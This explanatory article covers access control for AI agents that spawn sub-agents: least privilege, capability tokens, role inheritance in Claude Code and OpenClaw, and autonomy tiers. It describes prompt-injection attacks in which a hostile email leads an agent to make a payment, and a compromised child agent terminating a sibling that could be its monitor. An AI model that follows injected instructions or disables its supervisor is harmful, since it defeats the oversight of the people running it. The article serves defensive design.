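# Governing AI agent roles created at runtime: capability tiers, minimal tool grants, sandboxed trials and promotion

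## Agents, roles and the access-control ideas they rely on

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software, called the harness, builds the text the model reads (its context) and enforces the operator's limits. A language model can only produce text, so to act it emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments, such as reading the file at a given path or sending a payment of a given amount. The harness runs the function, adds the output to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model reports that the task is finished. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. It is sensible that this definition covers harmless-looking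 reads as well as bank transfers, because hostile text reaches the model through reads.

An agent's purpose depends on its role, which consists of its instructions, model, tools, data access and lifespan. Developers often write roles in advance, but in some systems a running agent can create another agent and define the new agent's role. This is called spawning. The creator is the parent and the new agent is the child.

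Suppose a company's accounts office has an assistant that can read the shared mailbox, search the order database, send email and make payments. A manager wants to know whether March's supplier invoices match what the company ordered, so the assistant spawns an "invoice checker". Its draft of the role specifies an instruction to compare each invoice with its order and list the discrepancies, a small and cheap model, a tool for reading invoices, a tool for looking up orders, and a lifetime of one hour. This role is reasonable, but the assistant could also have requested the whole mailbox and the payment tool in case they were useful, and the spawning mechanism would not have stopped it. The authority that the child agent actually receives is its grant, which covers the tools it can use, on which resources, for how long and how often. Systems differ in what they grant by default. A person or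 a program has to decide how large the grant should be, based only on a request written by a language model.

Computer security has worked on close relatives of this problem since the early 1970s, and most of the useful vocabulary dates from then.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The invoice checker never needs to make payments, so it should not be able to. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because nobody has to examine the agents that could not have sent the missing money.

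Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also wanted systems to deny access by default and list what is permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal that someone reports, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused, often without anyone noticing.

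Least privilege for an agent has to limit more than which tools it has. Surapani and colleagues apply it at five levels: the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, how much of the output goes back to the model, and what any sub-agent receives. Taking the payment tool away from the invoice checker covers only the first level. An order-lookup tool that accepts any query would still let the checker retrieve the entire supplier database.

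*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the day did not meet these requirements. The hardware kept each program inside its own memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system was acting on a user's behalf, so the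 mechanism did not always run. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, and nobody could test it completely.

Anderson's malicious user is a fair model of an agent that has gone wrong. Such an agent is already inside the system, holds valid credentials and makes up its actions as it goes. A prompt instruction never to make payments does not qualify as a reference monitor, because other text in the context can undo it and nobody can test a language model exhaustively. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a probabilistic monitor correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Training models to resist bad instructions is still worth doing. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a first filter that reduces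 the number of bad requests reaching the real check. That check is a gate in code outside the model that permits, denies or escalates each tool call before it runs.

Security engineers divide a gate's work into two jobs. In the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, a policy decision point computes whether the policies allow an access, and a policy enforcement point puts that decision into effect when a request arrives. For the invoice checker, the decision point would hold the rule that this role may read invoices dated March, and the enforcement point would be the code in front of the file store that blocks any call the rule doesn't allow. Separating the two lets a single policy govern many tools. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put the enforcement point: a check close to the model has plenty of information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one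 close to the resource is hard to bypass but may have no record of what the user wanted.

### Roles from an administrator, roles from a model

Role-based access control is the standard way of giving rights to people in organisations. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, attach rights to jobs, so that a doctor can prescribe medicine and a pharmacist can dispense it but not prescribe it. For a subject *s* (a user, or a program acting for one), let AR(*s*) be its active role and RA(*s*) the roles open to it. Let TA(*r*) be the transactions that role *r* permits, and let exec(*s*, *t*) mean that *s* can execute transaction *t*. They then need three rules:

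1. exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ AR(*s*) ≠ ∅. Nobody acts without a role.
2. AR(*s*) ⊆ RA(*s*). Nobody takes on a role that is not open to them.
3. exec(*s*, *t*) ⇒ *t* ∈ TA(AR(*s*)). Nobody goes beyond what the active role permits.

A transaction here is a procedure together with the data it touches. A bank teller recording a deposit and a supervisor correcting an error may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different procedures. Granting an agent a "record deposit" tool preserves that distinction, which is lost if the agent is given "write access to the ledger".

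Under the third rule, too, belonging to a role is necessary for a transaction but may not be sufficient. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee supervisor who holds the supervisor's role with some of its transactions disabled. A newly created agent on trial is in much the same position.

All of this assumes an administrator who allocates transactions to roles under the organisation's rules and admits people to those roles. Users cannot pass on their rights, so a doctor cannot give a nurse the power to prescribe. Roles change slowly, and the daily work is adding and removing members. Spawning undermines each of these assumptions. The assistant in the accounts office is a user of the system, yet it writes a new role, puts a new subject into it and requests the rights that go with it, for a job that will be over in an hour.

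Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that an administrator could write the policy beforehand. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions at installation, but an agent system has to predict the necessary privileges from a request in ordinary language. Their example is a browser agent whose user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers host code and track problems. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs different rights, but its context already holds text from the page, which a stranger may have written. Wiping the context before working out the new policy is safe, but it discards the agent's work so far.

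An agent that can create other agents can also undermine separation of duty. Ferraiolo and Kuhn illustrate this principle with the familiar rule that no one person should both initiate and authorize a payment. A static version permanently assigns the two roles to different people. A dynamic version lets one person hold both roles but not authorize a payment they initiated. If an agent can create its own approver and write the approver's instructions, it can formally satisfy either version while defeating its purpose.

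### The confused deputy and capability tokens

Even correctly chosen rights can be misused when one program holds them for several purposes. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a nearly true story about the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler was kept in a system directory and had permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

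The compiler had the right to access that file, although the user did not. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when somebody added the permission for statistics. Hardy locates the fault in a program that runs with authority from two sources and cannot indicate which one it is using. The engineers tried adding a system call to switch between the two, but they soon had applications that needed more than two sources of authority.

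In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call this kind of authority ambient, meaning that the program exercises it without selecting it. They compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone deemed worthy. An agent's credentials are often ambient. The harness logs in once, and every later call has the account's full authority, regardless of what prompted the call.

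Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the debugging output. Since a capability both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler. Capability tokens for agents apply the same idea to tool calls. For example, a token might let its holder read March's invoices until five o'clock and do nothing else.

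Tokens suit spawning better than access lists do. An access list names the subjects who may use a resource, so someone has to keep the names current. Miller and colleagues say this works when the subjects are few and stable, like the staff of a company. In capability systems, programs constantly create new subjects and pass each of them some of their own authority. This is called attenuation when each step can only keep or narrow the authority. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different, contrary to a common belief that they are two views of the same table of permissions.

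Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, although they found no agent framework that enforces the discipline from end to end. The claim that it cannot arise seems too strong for agents. Hardy's compiler always had the right purpose and lacked only a way to specify which authority served it. An agent that holds both a mailbox token and a payment token, by contrast, may explicitly select the payment token after reading a persuasive email. The discipline reliably prevents misuse only of authority that the agent never received, which is a good reason to have a separate child agent read the invoices.

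In AI, "capability" also refers to what a model is able to do. A capability tier classifies a model by its demonstrated ability, whereas a capability token permits an action. Ability and permission are separate, so a mediocre model with a payment token can empty an account that a brilliant model with no tokens can't draw on. Policy separately sets an agent's allowed autonomy, which is how much it may do without a human.

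### Prompt injection

The persuasive email is an example of prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that the weakness exists because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. A harness can't strip out every instruction that arrives from outside, because agents need tool documentation, which consists of such instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the situation to web pages that load other people's scripts. Browsers can manage these scripts because they know where each one came from and can confine it, but agents can't yet do either reliably with the text they read.

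Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a way to bypass authorization, and trace an attack through an invoice task much like the one above. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that calls for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service has checked who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request. In their view, the harm depends much more on how much authority was available at that moment than on how clever the text was.

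Creating roles at runtime gives an attacker an earlier chance to interfere. If the assistant reads the hostile email before it drafts the invoice checker, the attacker's text can influence the draft, and the child agent may start with a mail tool it doesn't need. The parent agent's justification for a tool is therefore weak evidence that the child needs it.

The usual measure of the danger is the attack success rate, the share of attacked test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Many published rates come from AgentDojo, a test suite by Debenedetti and colleagues. They gave agents 97 realistic tasks in four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking) and planted attackers' instructions in the data. The first version had 629 security cases. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to determine whether the agent did the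 user's task and whether it did the attacker's.

A low attack success rate can mislead, because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. This is partly why the more capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests. Testers therefore also report how many user tasks were completed. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model in front of each tool call, measures both. The rate also counts a stray email and an emptied bank account as one success each, so it gives little idea of how much harm a smaller tool grant would have prevented.

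### From spawn request to promotion

A system that creates roles at runtime can apply these ideas in sequence. The parent submits a spawn request proposing a role. The harness looks up the capability tier of the model that will fill the role, and policy fixes how much autonomy that tier allows. The harness then reduces the requested toolset to what the task needs and removes anything that exceeds the parent's authority. The child begins its trial in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials its code can reach, and a gate checks each of its tool calls. Evidence from the trial supports a recorded decision to widen the role's authority or relax its supervision (promotion), or to do the reverse (demotion). Researchers have mostly published these steps separately, and how they work together remains largely untested.

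## How a new agent is created and what it inherits

A spawn request can specify seven things about a child agent: its instructions, its model, its tools, the files and directories it works in, which parts of its parent's memory it inherits, how long it lives, and whether it can spawn agents of its own. The accounts assistant's draft of the invoice checker specified only the instructions, model, tools and lifetime. The harness supplies a default for anything a request leaves out, so the defaults determine much of a child's authority.

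Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents these defaults for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as of November 2026. A role in Claude Code is a short text file that requires only a name and a description.

| Part of the request | What would suit the invoice checker | Claude Code's default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Compare March's invoices with the orders and list discrepancies | The role's own prompt, plus a task message written by the parent |
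| Model | A small, cheap one | The parent's model |
| Tools | Read invoices, look up orders | Every tool available to child agents |
| Paths | The folder of March invoices | The main conversation's working directory |
| Memory | Nothing beyond the task | No conversation history, but the project's standing instruction files |
| Lifetime | One hour | Until it finishes, unless the file caps its turns |
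| Right to spawn | None | Yes, down to three layers below the main conversation |

Claude Code withholds a few tools from all ordinary children. Most children run in the background and get a smaller set of built-in tools, which still includes the command line, file editing and web access. They also keep every tool from the outside services the user has connected. Leaving the tool list out of the file therefore grants a child nearly everything, which reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of denying by default. Misspelling the field name can do the same, because Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognize and reports no error in the session. Mistakes inside the tool list are safer, because the child usually fails to start if none of the listed names matches an available tool.

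Some settings also change others. Giving a role persistent memory, a directory of notes kept between conversations, automatically enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files. Someone who listed only search tools for a code reviewer may not expect it to be able to write files.

### Who sets the terms

Harnesses differ in how much of the request they leave to the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. In one of them, Prometheus, the developers fixed everything beforehand, including each step's tools. The step that edits code has five file tools, and the step that verifies a fix can only run commands.

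OpenCode has preset agents for jobs such as building, planning and exploring a codebase, and each can use a different model. Its tools can pause to ask for approval, and the user can approve once, approve permanently or refuse. Once the user has approved a shell command, OpenCode has no operating-system sandbox to limit which files the command touches.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, gives the model a tool for spawning sub-agents and another for requesting wider sandbox access mid-session. The harness rebuilds the list of tools before every call to the model. The operating system confines Codex CLI's commands, so the sandbox boundary is firmer than OpenCode's, but it can change during a session. Anyone auditing a child agent's authority in a harness like this therefore needs the later requests as well as the grant made at spawning.

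In Claude Code, users, administrators and third-party plugins supply the role files, while the model picks a role, writes the task message and can override the file's choice of model. A user can also ask the model to write a new role file, which Claude Code usually detects within seconds and uses for the next delegation. According to the quickstart, the user should check that the file matches the request. This check is the main safeguard against a role with too many tools, but a hurried user can skip it.

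Each conversation in Claude Code also has a permission mode, which determines which tool calls need the user's approval. A role file can set a mode for the child, but Claude Code ignores this setting if the main conversation skips approval prompts, accepts file edits automatically or leaves approvals to a classifier. The child then runs in the main conversation's mode. A reviewer meant to run in the read-only planning mode would lose that protection, although its tool list would still apply. A child that inherits the mode that skips approval prompts has full access to the system with nobody approving its actions, and Anthropic warns that children may have different instructions and behave less cautiously than the main agent.

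When the main conversation asks for approval in the ordinary way, the child runs in the mode its file sets, which can be looser than its parent's. For example, the child might accept its own file edits automatically where its parent would have had to ask. The only mode the file can't set is the one that skips prompts, a limit added in version 2.1.267. Roles from plugins can't set a mode at all. These rules fall short of attenuation because a strict parent can have a laxer child and a permissive parent can't hand on a stricter mode.

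Permission given to a child agent can also extend to its parent. When a background child needs approval and the user gives an answer that lasts for the session, Anthropic applies that answer to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user who means to approve an action only for the invoice checker may also be approving it for the accounts assistant. Messages between agents don't count as the user's approval and can't change another agent's permission settings.

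In Claude Code, an agent running as the main conversation can have a list that limits which roles it may create. If a child agent's file contains the same kind of list, Claude Code ignores it, and the child can create any available role. By default, up to 20 child agents can run at once, with no limit on the total over a session.

### How research systems admit a generated role

Coding agents mostly choose among roles that somebody has written down. Some research systems invent roles for each task, and so they need a test for admitting them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGen*, describe one in detail. A model called the Architect reads the task and writes three candidate roles. Each role is a tuple

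*r* = (*N*, *D*, *S*, *U*, *C*),

where *N* is its name, *D* its description, *S* and *U* the templates for its system and user prompts, and *C* the set of capabilities or tools available to it.

The first filter looks at the prompt template. It must fit a required format, with placeholders in the right places, and contain no word from a list of restricted keywords. The second filter removes near-duplicates. MetaGen converts each role's description into a vector and scores candidate *c* by

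*S*(*c*) = λ · min *d*(*c*, *r*) + (1 − λ) · min *d*(*c*, *r′*),

where *d* is the distance between two descriptions, *r* ranges over the roles already in the library, *r′* ranges over the other candidates, and λ sets the balance between them. The highest-scoring candidates above a threshold join the pool from which MetaGen picks a team. If the team's answer passes the task's own checks, MetaGen saves the most effective new roles and gives them priority in later tasks.

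Removing generated roles lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 92.1% on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 93.5% to 91.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The final check measures the quality of the whole team's answer, so a useless role can be saved along with a good one.

None of the checks tests what a role should have the authority to do. The tool set *C* is part of every role's definition, but neither filter compares it with what the task needs or what the requester was allowed to do. The restricted keywords come closest, but they apply only to the wording of the prompt. The novelty score may work against least privilege. Suppose the library holds an invoice checker with a payment tool, and the Architect proposes one with the same description but no payment tool. The distance between the two is zero, so the safer version scores as a duplicate. Saving roles introduces a similar bias, because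 a role that succeeds goes into the library with any tools it didn't need. This does little harm on the mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions that Wang and colleagues used, where a surplus tool has nothing valuable to damage. A company that used the method in its accounts office would have to add a check on each role's authority.

Other systems limit the shape of the team. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, built FirmHive to search the software inside devices such as routers for security flaws. Every agent can spawn children, and each child starts with a clean context and one object to examine. There are only three types of agent, for directories, files and functions, and the system limits the tree's depth and width. An agent stops when it finishes, fails or reaches its limit on steps or time. FirmHive reported 1,802 vulnerabilities, of which 71%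 were real. Zhang and colleagues introduced the limits to control cost and duplicated work, but tying each child to one directory or file also narrows what it works on, which MetaGen's filters never do. The isolation is incomplete because all the agents publish findings to a shared store that the others can query, so misleading text could spread between them.

### What inheritance can break

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) is about authority. It examines whether damage can spread to other agents once an attacker has taken control of one through injected text. It assumes that the user is honest and that the computer itself is uncompromised at the start.

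They model the agents as a tree. The main agent *a*₀ is the root, and an edge (*a*, *b*) in the set *E* means that *a* spawned *b*. Each agent has a role ρ(*b*), and τ(ρ(*b*)) is the set of tools and services that the role is authorized to use. A second set, κ(*b*), holds the agent's rights over the structure of the tree, such as spawning, delegating and terminating other agents. (They call these rights capabilities, in the sense of authority.) The agent's accessible memory is *m*(*b*). A child can inherit all of its parent's memory, a selection or none. It can be session-based, keeping up a running conversation, or task-oriented, doing one job and reporting back. A correct system then has to preserve three invariants:

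1. Termination scope: Terminate(*a*, *b*) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(*a*) ∧ ((*a*, *b*) ∈ *E* ∨ *a* = *a*₀). An agent needs the right to terminate, and can use it only on its own children unless it is the main agent.
2. Memory isolation: *m*(*b*) ⊆ *m*(*a*) if the child inherits everything, *m*(*b*) ⊆ σ(*a*, *b*) if it inherits a selection σ(*a*, *b*) made by the parent, and *m*(*b*) ⊆ ∅ if it inherits nothing.
3. Resource access: Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)). A child reaches only what its role allows.

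The invariants are only as strict as the settings they refer to. If the settings let every child inherit everything, the system satisfies the second invariant but still passes whatever an attacker has planted to each child. A role whose list includes the command line also satisfies the third invariant, which compares the child only with its role, not its parent.

Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw, which they describe as the most-starred open-source personal agent on GitHub, and demonstrated four failures. They kept most of the default settings but enabled command-line access.

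The first failure breaks memory isolation. The experimenters gave the main agent a private rule to read a certain file whenever a particular word came up. The agent then spawned a child to tell jokes about history, and the child followed the rule too, although nobody had given it that rule. OpenClaw also merges the parent's login credentials into the child's as a fallback. If every spawn copies the whole memory, one injected instruction in the main agent reaches all of its descendants. A task-oriented child is partly protected, because the instruction reaches it only if the parent includes the contaminated passage in the starting prompt.

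Ordinary children in Claude Code have the same protection. They don't see an injected email that the parent has read unless the parent repeats it in the task message. But Claude Code also has forks, which are children that receive the entire conversation along with the parent's system prompt, model and tools. By default, the model can start a fork on its own. A fork also costs less than a fresh child that needs the same background, because it reuses text the provider has already processed. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that a carelessly created child used for review inherits the conversation it was supposed to audit independently. Using a fork as the invoice checker would defeat the purpose of keeping hostile invoices away from the assistant's payment tool, because the fork has that tool too.

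OpenClaw's second failure concerns resource access. By default, its children receive every tool except four for managing sessions, whatever their role. In a test, a child whose original instructions had nothing to do with running commands ran an untrusted program and set it to start again at the next login, and the framework never intervened. This shows that a child receives a dangerous tool merely because the system has one. It doesn't establish that an untouched installation would allow the same thing, because the experimenters had turned on the command line themselves.

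The third failure is stale state, which Cai and colleagues treat as an extension of memory isolation over time. A child normally works from a snapshot taken when it was spawned, so if the user corrects an instruction, or the parent finds and deletes an injected one, the child carries on with the old version. Claude Code lets a parent send corrections to a running child, but the parent has to realize that the child needs one. The OpenClaw demonstration showed the familiar problem of relying on a check after the thing checked has changed. The main agent checked a shared file and recorded it as safe while a child was changing it, and the record stayed in place. The experiment did not test the more worrying case, in which a child acts on an instruction that its parent has already deleted, though that case follows from the model.

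The fourth failure violates termination scope. The main agent spawned one child to report the price of Bitcoin and another to keep updating it. When the experimenters told the reporter to terminate the updater, it did so, although the two were siblings and their parent had not authorized the termination. Losing a price feed matters little, and the owner would probably notice. But if a sibling were monitoring the others for misbehaviour, the same weakness would let a compromised agent terminate its own supervisor.

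Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better on some of this. They create only task-oriented children, which removes the route by which one sibling terminated another, and each child starts from a prompt written for its role instead of a copy of everything. Stale state remains a problem in both. Neither enforces a mapping from roles to tools, although both expose less to the child, and Hermes asks the user to confirm commands containing certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to missing features, so a future version that adds persistent children could bring the weaknesses back.

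They repeated the OpenClaw attacks with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and all five reproduced the core failures. This is good evidence that the fault lies in the framework. They also conclude that changing the model brings no meaningful improvement in security, but the test cannot support this because they give no success rates, and a model that refused nine times in ten would still count as susceptible. A better model might well refuse more often, though it would still be working in a framework that lacks the checks.

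### Repairs that exist on paper

Cai and colleagues propose three repairs and explain how each would have stopped the failures. They report no implementation or measurements, so we don't know how much the repairs would slow the system, how often they would wrongly block work, or how well they would resist a determined attacker.

To limit inherited memory, the harness would divide the parent's memory into segments and label each one by sensitivity, for example as public, local to a task, or privileged. A child would receive only the segments that its role is cleared to see. The jokes agent would never have received the private rule, which belonged to the main agent's task. This works only if the labels are accurate, and the proposal leaves the labelling to future work. Even accurate sensitivity labels wouldn't reliably stop injected instructions, because they measure how much harm a leak would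 do rather than whether the source can be trusted. A hostile email from a supplier may contain nothing secret and so pass the filter. Labels recording where each segment came from would be more useful against injection.

For stale state, they suggest a log that parent and children can all read and to which entries can only be added. Before acting on an item *c* that it inherited at time *t*₀, child *b* would check

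valid(*c*, *b*, *t*₀) ⇔ there is no entry ⟨revoke, seg(*c*), *t*⟩ with *t* > *t*₀,

where seg(*c*) is the segment containing the item. Deleting an injected instruction from the parent would then disable every copy. As written, the formula looks only for revocations, while their own example of the shared file needs an update to count as well. A child might also skip the check, which is why they favour a stronger version in which the harness performs it whenever an agent tries to save a result. Even that version would miss conclusions that the child had already drawn from the revoked text and written down in its own words.

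The third repair is a registry of rights, covering both resource access and termination. When a parent spawns a child, it registers the child's tools, which its role determines, and its structural rights. The parent can't register anything it doesn't hold itself. A gate checks the registry before each action and denies anything not registered. Each right to terminate applies to a named target, so the Bitcoin reporter would have had no right to terminate its sibling. Cai and colleagues state as a theorem, without a proof, that a child under this scheme never exceeds its registered rights, but that holds only if every action passes through the gate. They say that the reporter terminated its sibling through its own reasoning rather than a distinct tool call, and that the registry would catch this too. It is hard to see how, because a model's reasoning affects other programs only when the harness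 executes something. If the harness executes a general shell command, the gate has to recognize a termination inside it.

Nobody can change the registered rights after the child has started. This stops an attacker from persuading the system to widen the grant. Codex CLI, by contrast, lets the model ask for more. Fixed rights also mean that the system can't promote a child that has done well, or withdraw a single tool from one that has begun to misbehave, without terminating the child and spawning a replacement.

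The registry also needs a table of the tools each role requires. An administrator can write that table for a fixed set of roles, but it will have no entry for the invoice checker that the accounts assistant creates at runtime. If the assistant supplies the entry itself, the registry will enforce whatever the assistant asked for, up to the limit of the assistant's own authority.

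## Deciding how much a model may do unsupervised

A role's tools determine what it can access and change, but not how much work it may do before a person reviews it. A manager might read the invoice checker's list of discrepancies before anyone acts on it, or the checker might be allowed to write to the suppliers itself. The harness has to set this limit within seconds of the spawn request, for a role that has never run. The model that will fill the role is usually known, though, and a capability tier records in advance what that model can do.

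### Ability as a ceiling on permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for reviewing AI projects at ExxonMobil that rates ability and permission separately. The autonomous capability level (C1 to C5) covers what a system can technically do, and the allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5) covers what the organisation lets it do.

| Level | Ability (C) | Permission (A) |
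| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recognizes patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does one bounded task each time a person invokes it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, and people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and calls tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carries out multi-step work under supervision, with actions that people approve, can reverse or can mitigate |
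| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints, with nobody approving the steps |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

A system's ability level is also the highest permission level it can have, so a C3 system can receive at most A3. Reviewers assess ability first and then ask whether the risk at that ceiling is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider lower levels. For a system of ability *c*, the procedure amounts to

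allowed level = max { *a* ≤ *c* : the risk at level *a* is acceptable }.

If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the system needs a redesign before anyone deploys it.

How much a system may do unsupervised should depend on the risks of the work as well as the system's ability, as two of the company's systems show. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 work but runs at A3, because unsupervised repairs can corrupt other data downstream. The other answers engineers' questions about oil-field operations, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 work but runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Engineers can check a data repair against the original records and undo it, but they can't resize equipment once it is down a well. Zheng and colleagues leave to later work whether different reviewers would assign the same levels, and they don't measure how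 many errors the lower levels prevented.

The data-repair system also complicates any scheme that looks up tiers one agent at a time. Each of its sub-agents is only C3, but the supervisor agent chains them together so that one finds a gap, another diagnoses the cause and a third starts the repair, which makes the whole system C4. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for describing banks' agents, warns that actions can combine in a similar way. One agent can retrieve data, a second can construct a transaction and a third can submit it, although none could make the payment alone. A harness that checks only the child's tier would miss these combinations, so it also needs a limit on what the whole tree of agents can do together.

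The one-to-one ceiling seems too strict for simple systems. In a similar scale from Hsu and colleagues, the highest tier, T4, covers agents that act without anyone approving at the time. Their example is a model that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds under preset rules. Under the ExxonMobil definitions, a fraud model that only recognizes patterns would be C1 and could run only when a person invoked it. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, but their table doesn't allow this. The ceiling makes more sense if *c* stands for ability at the particular job. A small model that reliably matches invoice numbers could then do so unsupervised, even if it plans badly.

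### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy does not simply follow from its ability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role. An operator directs all the work, and a collaborator shares it. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads, an approver responds only when the agent is blocked or needs a signature, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off.

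One example describes an agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request each time. Asked to explain the economic effects of generative AI, the approver-level agent stops when it needs a login, while the observer-level agent works around the obstacle and continues. A developer using a better model doesn't have to choose the observer-level design. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' internally built agents by risk, has adopted these five levels.

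The scale needs care when agents create other agents, because Feng and colleagues count an AI as a possible user. Suppose the invoice checker must ask the accounts assistant before it writes to a supplier. The assistant can then approve a message that no person has seen, and a hostile email may have influenced the assistant as well. So the harness shouldn't count a parent agent's approval as human supervision.

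Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which an evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent fails, a standby user offers approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needed to pass determines its level, and reaching the lowest level can take five rounds. This looks to me like a measure of ability, since it finds how much help the agent needs rather than how much its developer chose to require, although they present it as a measure of autonomy separate from capability. It is therefore a good way to set the ceiling *c*, but it doesn't measure how bad the failures are, so risk still has to be assessed separately.

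Even a well-chosen level can change in practice. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent belongs in T2 if a person approves each material action. If the logs show people approving everything by reflex, the agent is really in T3, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or a defined hazard arises. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally planting harmless but incorrect actions to see whether reviewers catch them.

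### Benchmarks as evidence for a tier

Assigning a model to a tier requires evidence, and most of the available evidence comes from benchmarks. The main result is usually the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much this measure leaves out. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and arranged them in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

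The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The stricter score is the probability that four answers drawn from the six are correct on all four variants, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets *c*ⱼ of its six answers right on variant *j*, its score on the family is

∏ⱼ C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. A single wrong answer among the 24 cuts the family's score to one third. By this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

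These results are better evidence about how to build a tier than about how often an agent would fail at office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and gave the models no tools. People also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, and nobody tested their consistency.

The gap between models widens when scoring requires consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict score, partly because it refused some harmless questions. The smallest models did far worse, with GPT-6 Luna scoring 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 19%. Their low scores matter for spawning because a parent often has good reason to pick a small, cheap model for a child.

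Scores also depended on reasoning effort and input format. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% at its highest effort and 35% at low effort, so a tier earned at one setting shouldn't carry over to the other. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on families of text questions, but between 64% and 89% on those with images. An invoice checker that reads typed data may therefore warrant more freedom than one that reads scans, even with the same model and instructions.

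Differences between jobs can be larger still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these rates may not apply to the tasks they kept. Success rates also depend on how uncertain results are counted. The Rundown AI noted that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out uncertain results.

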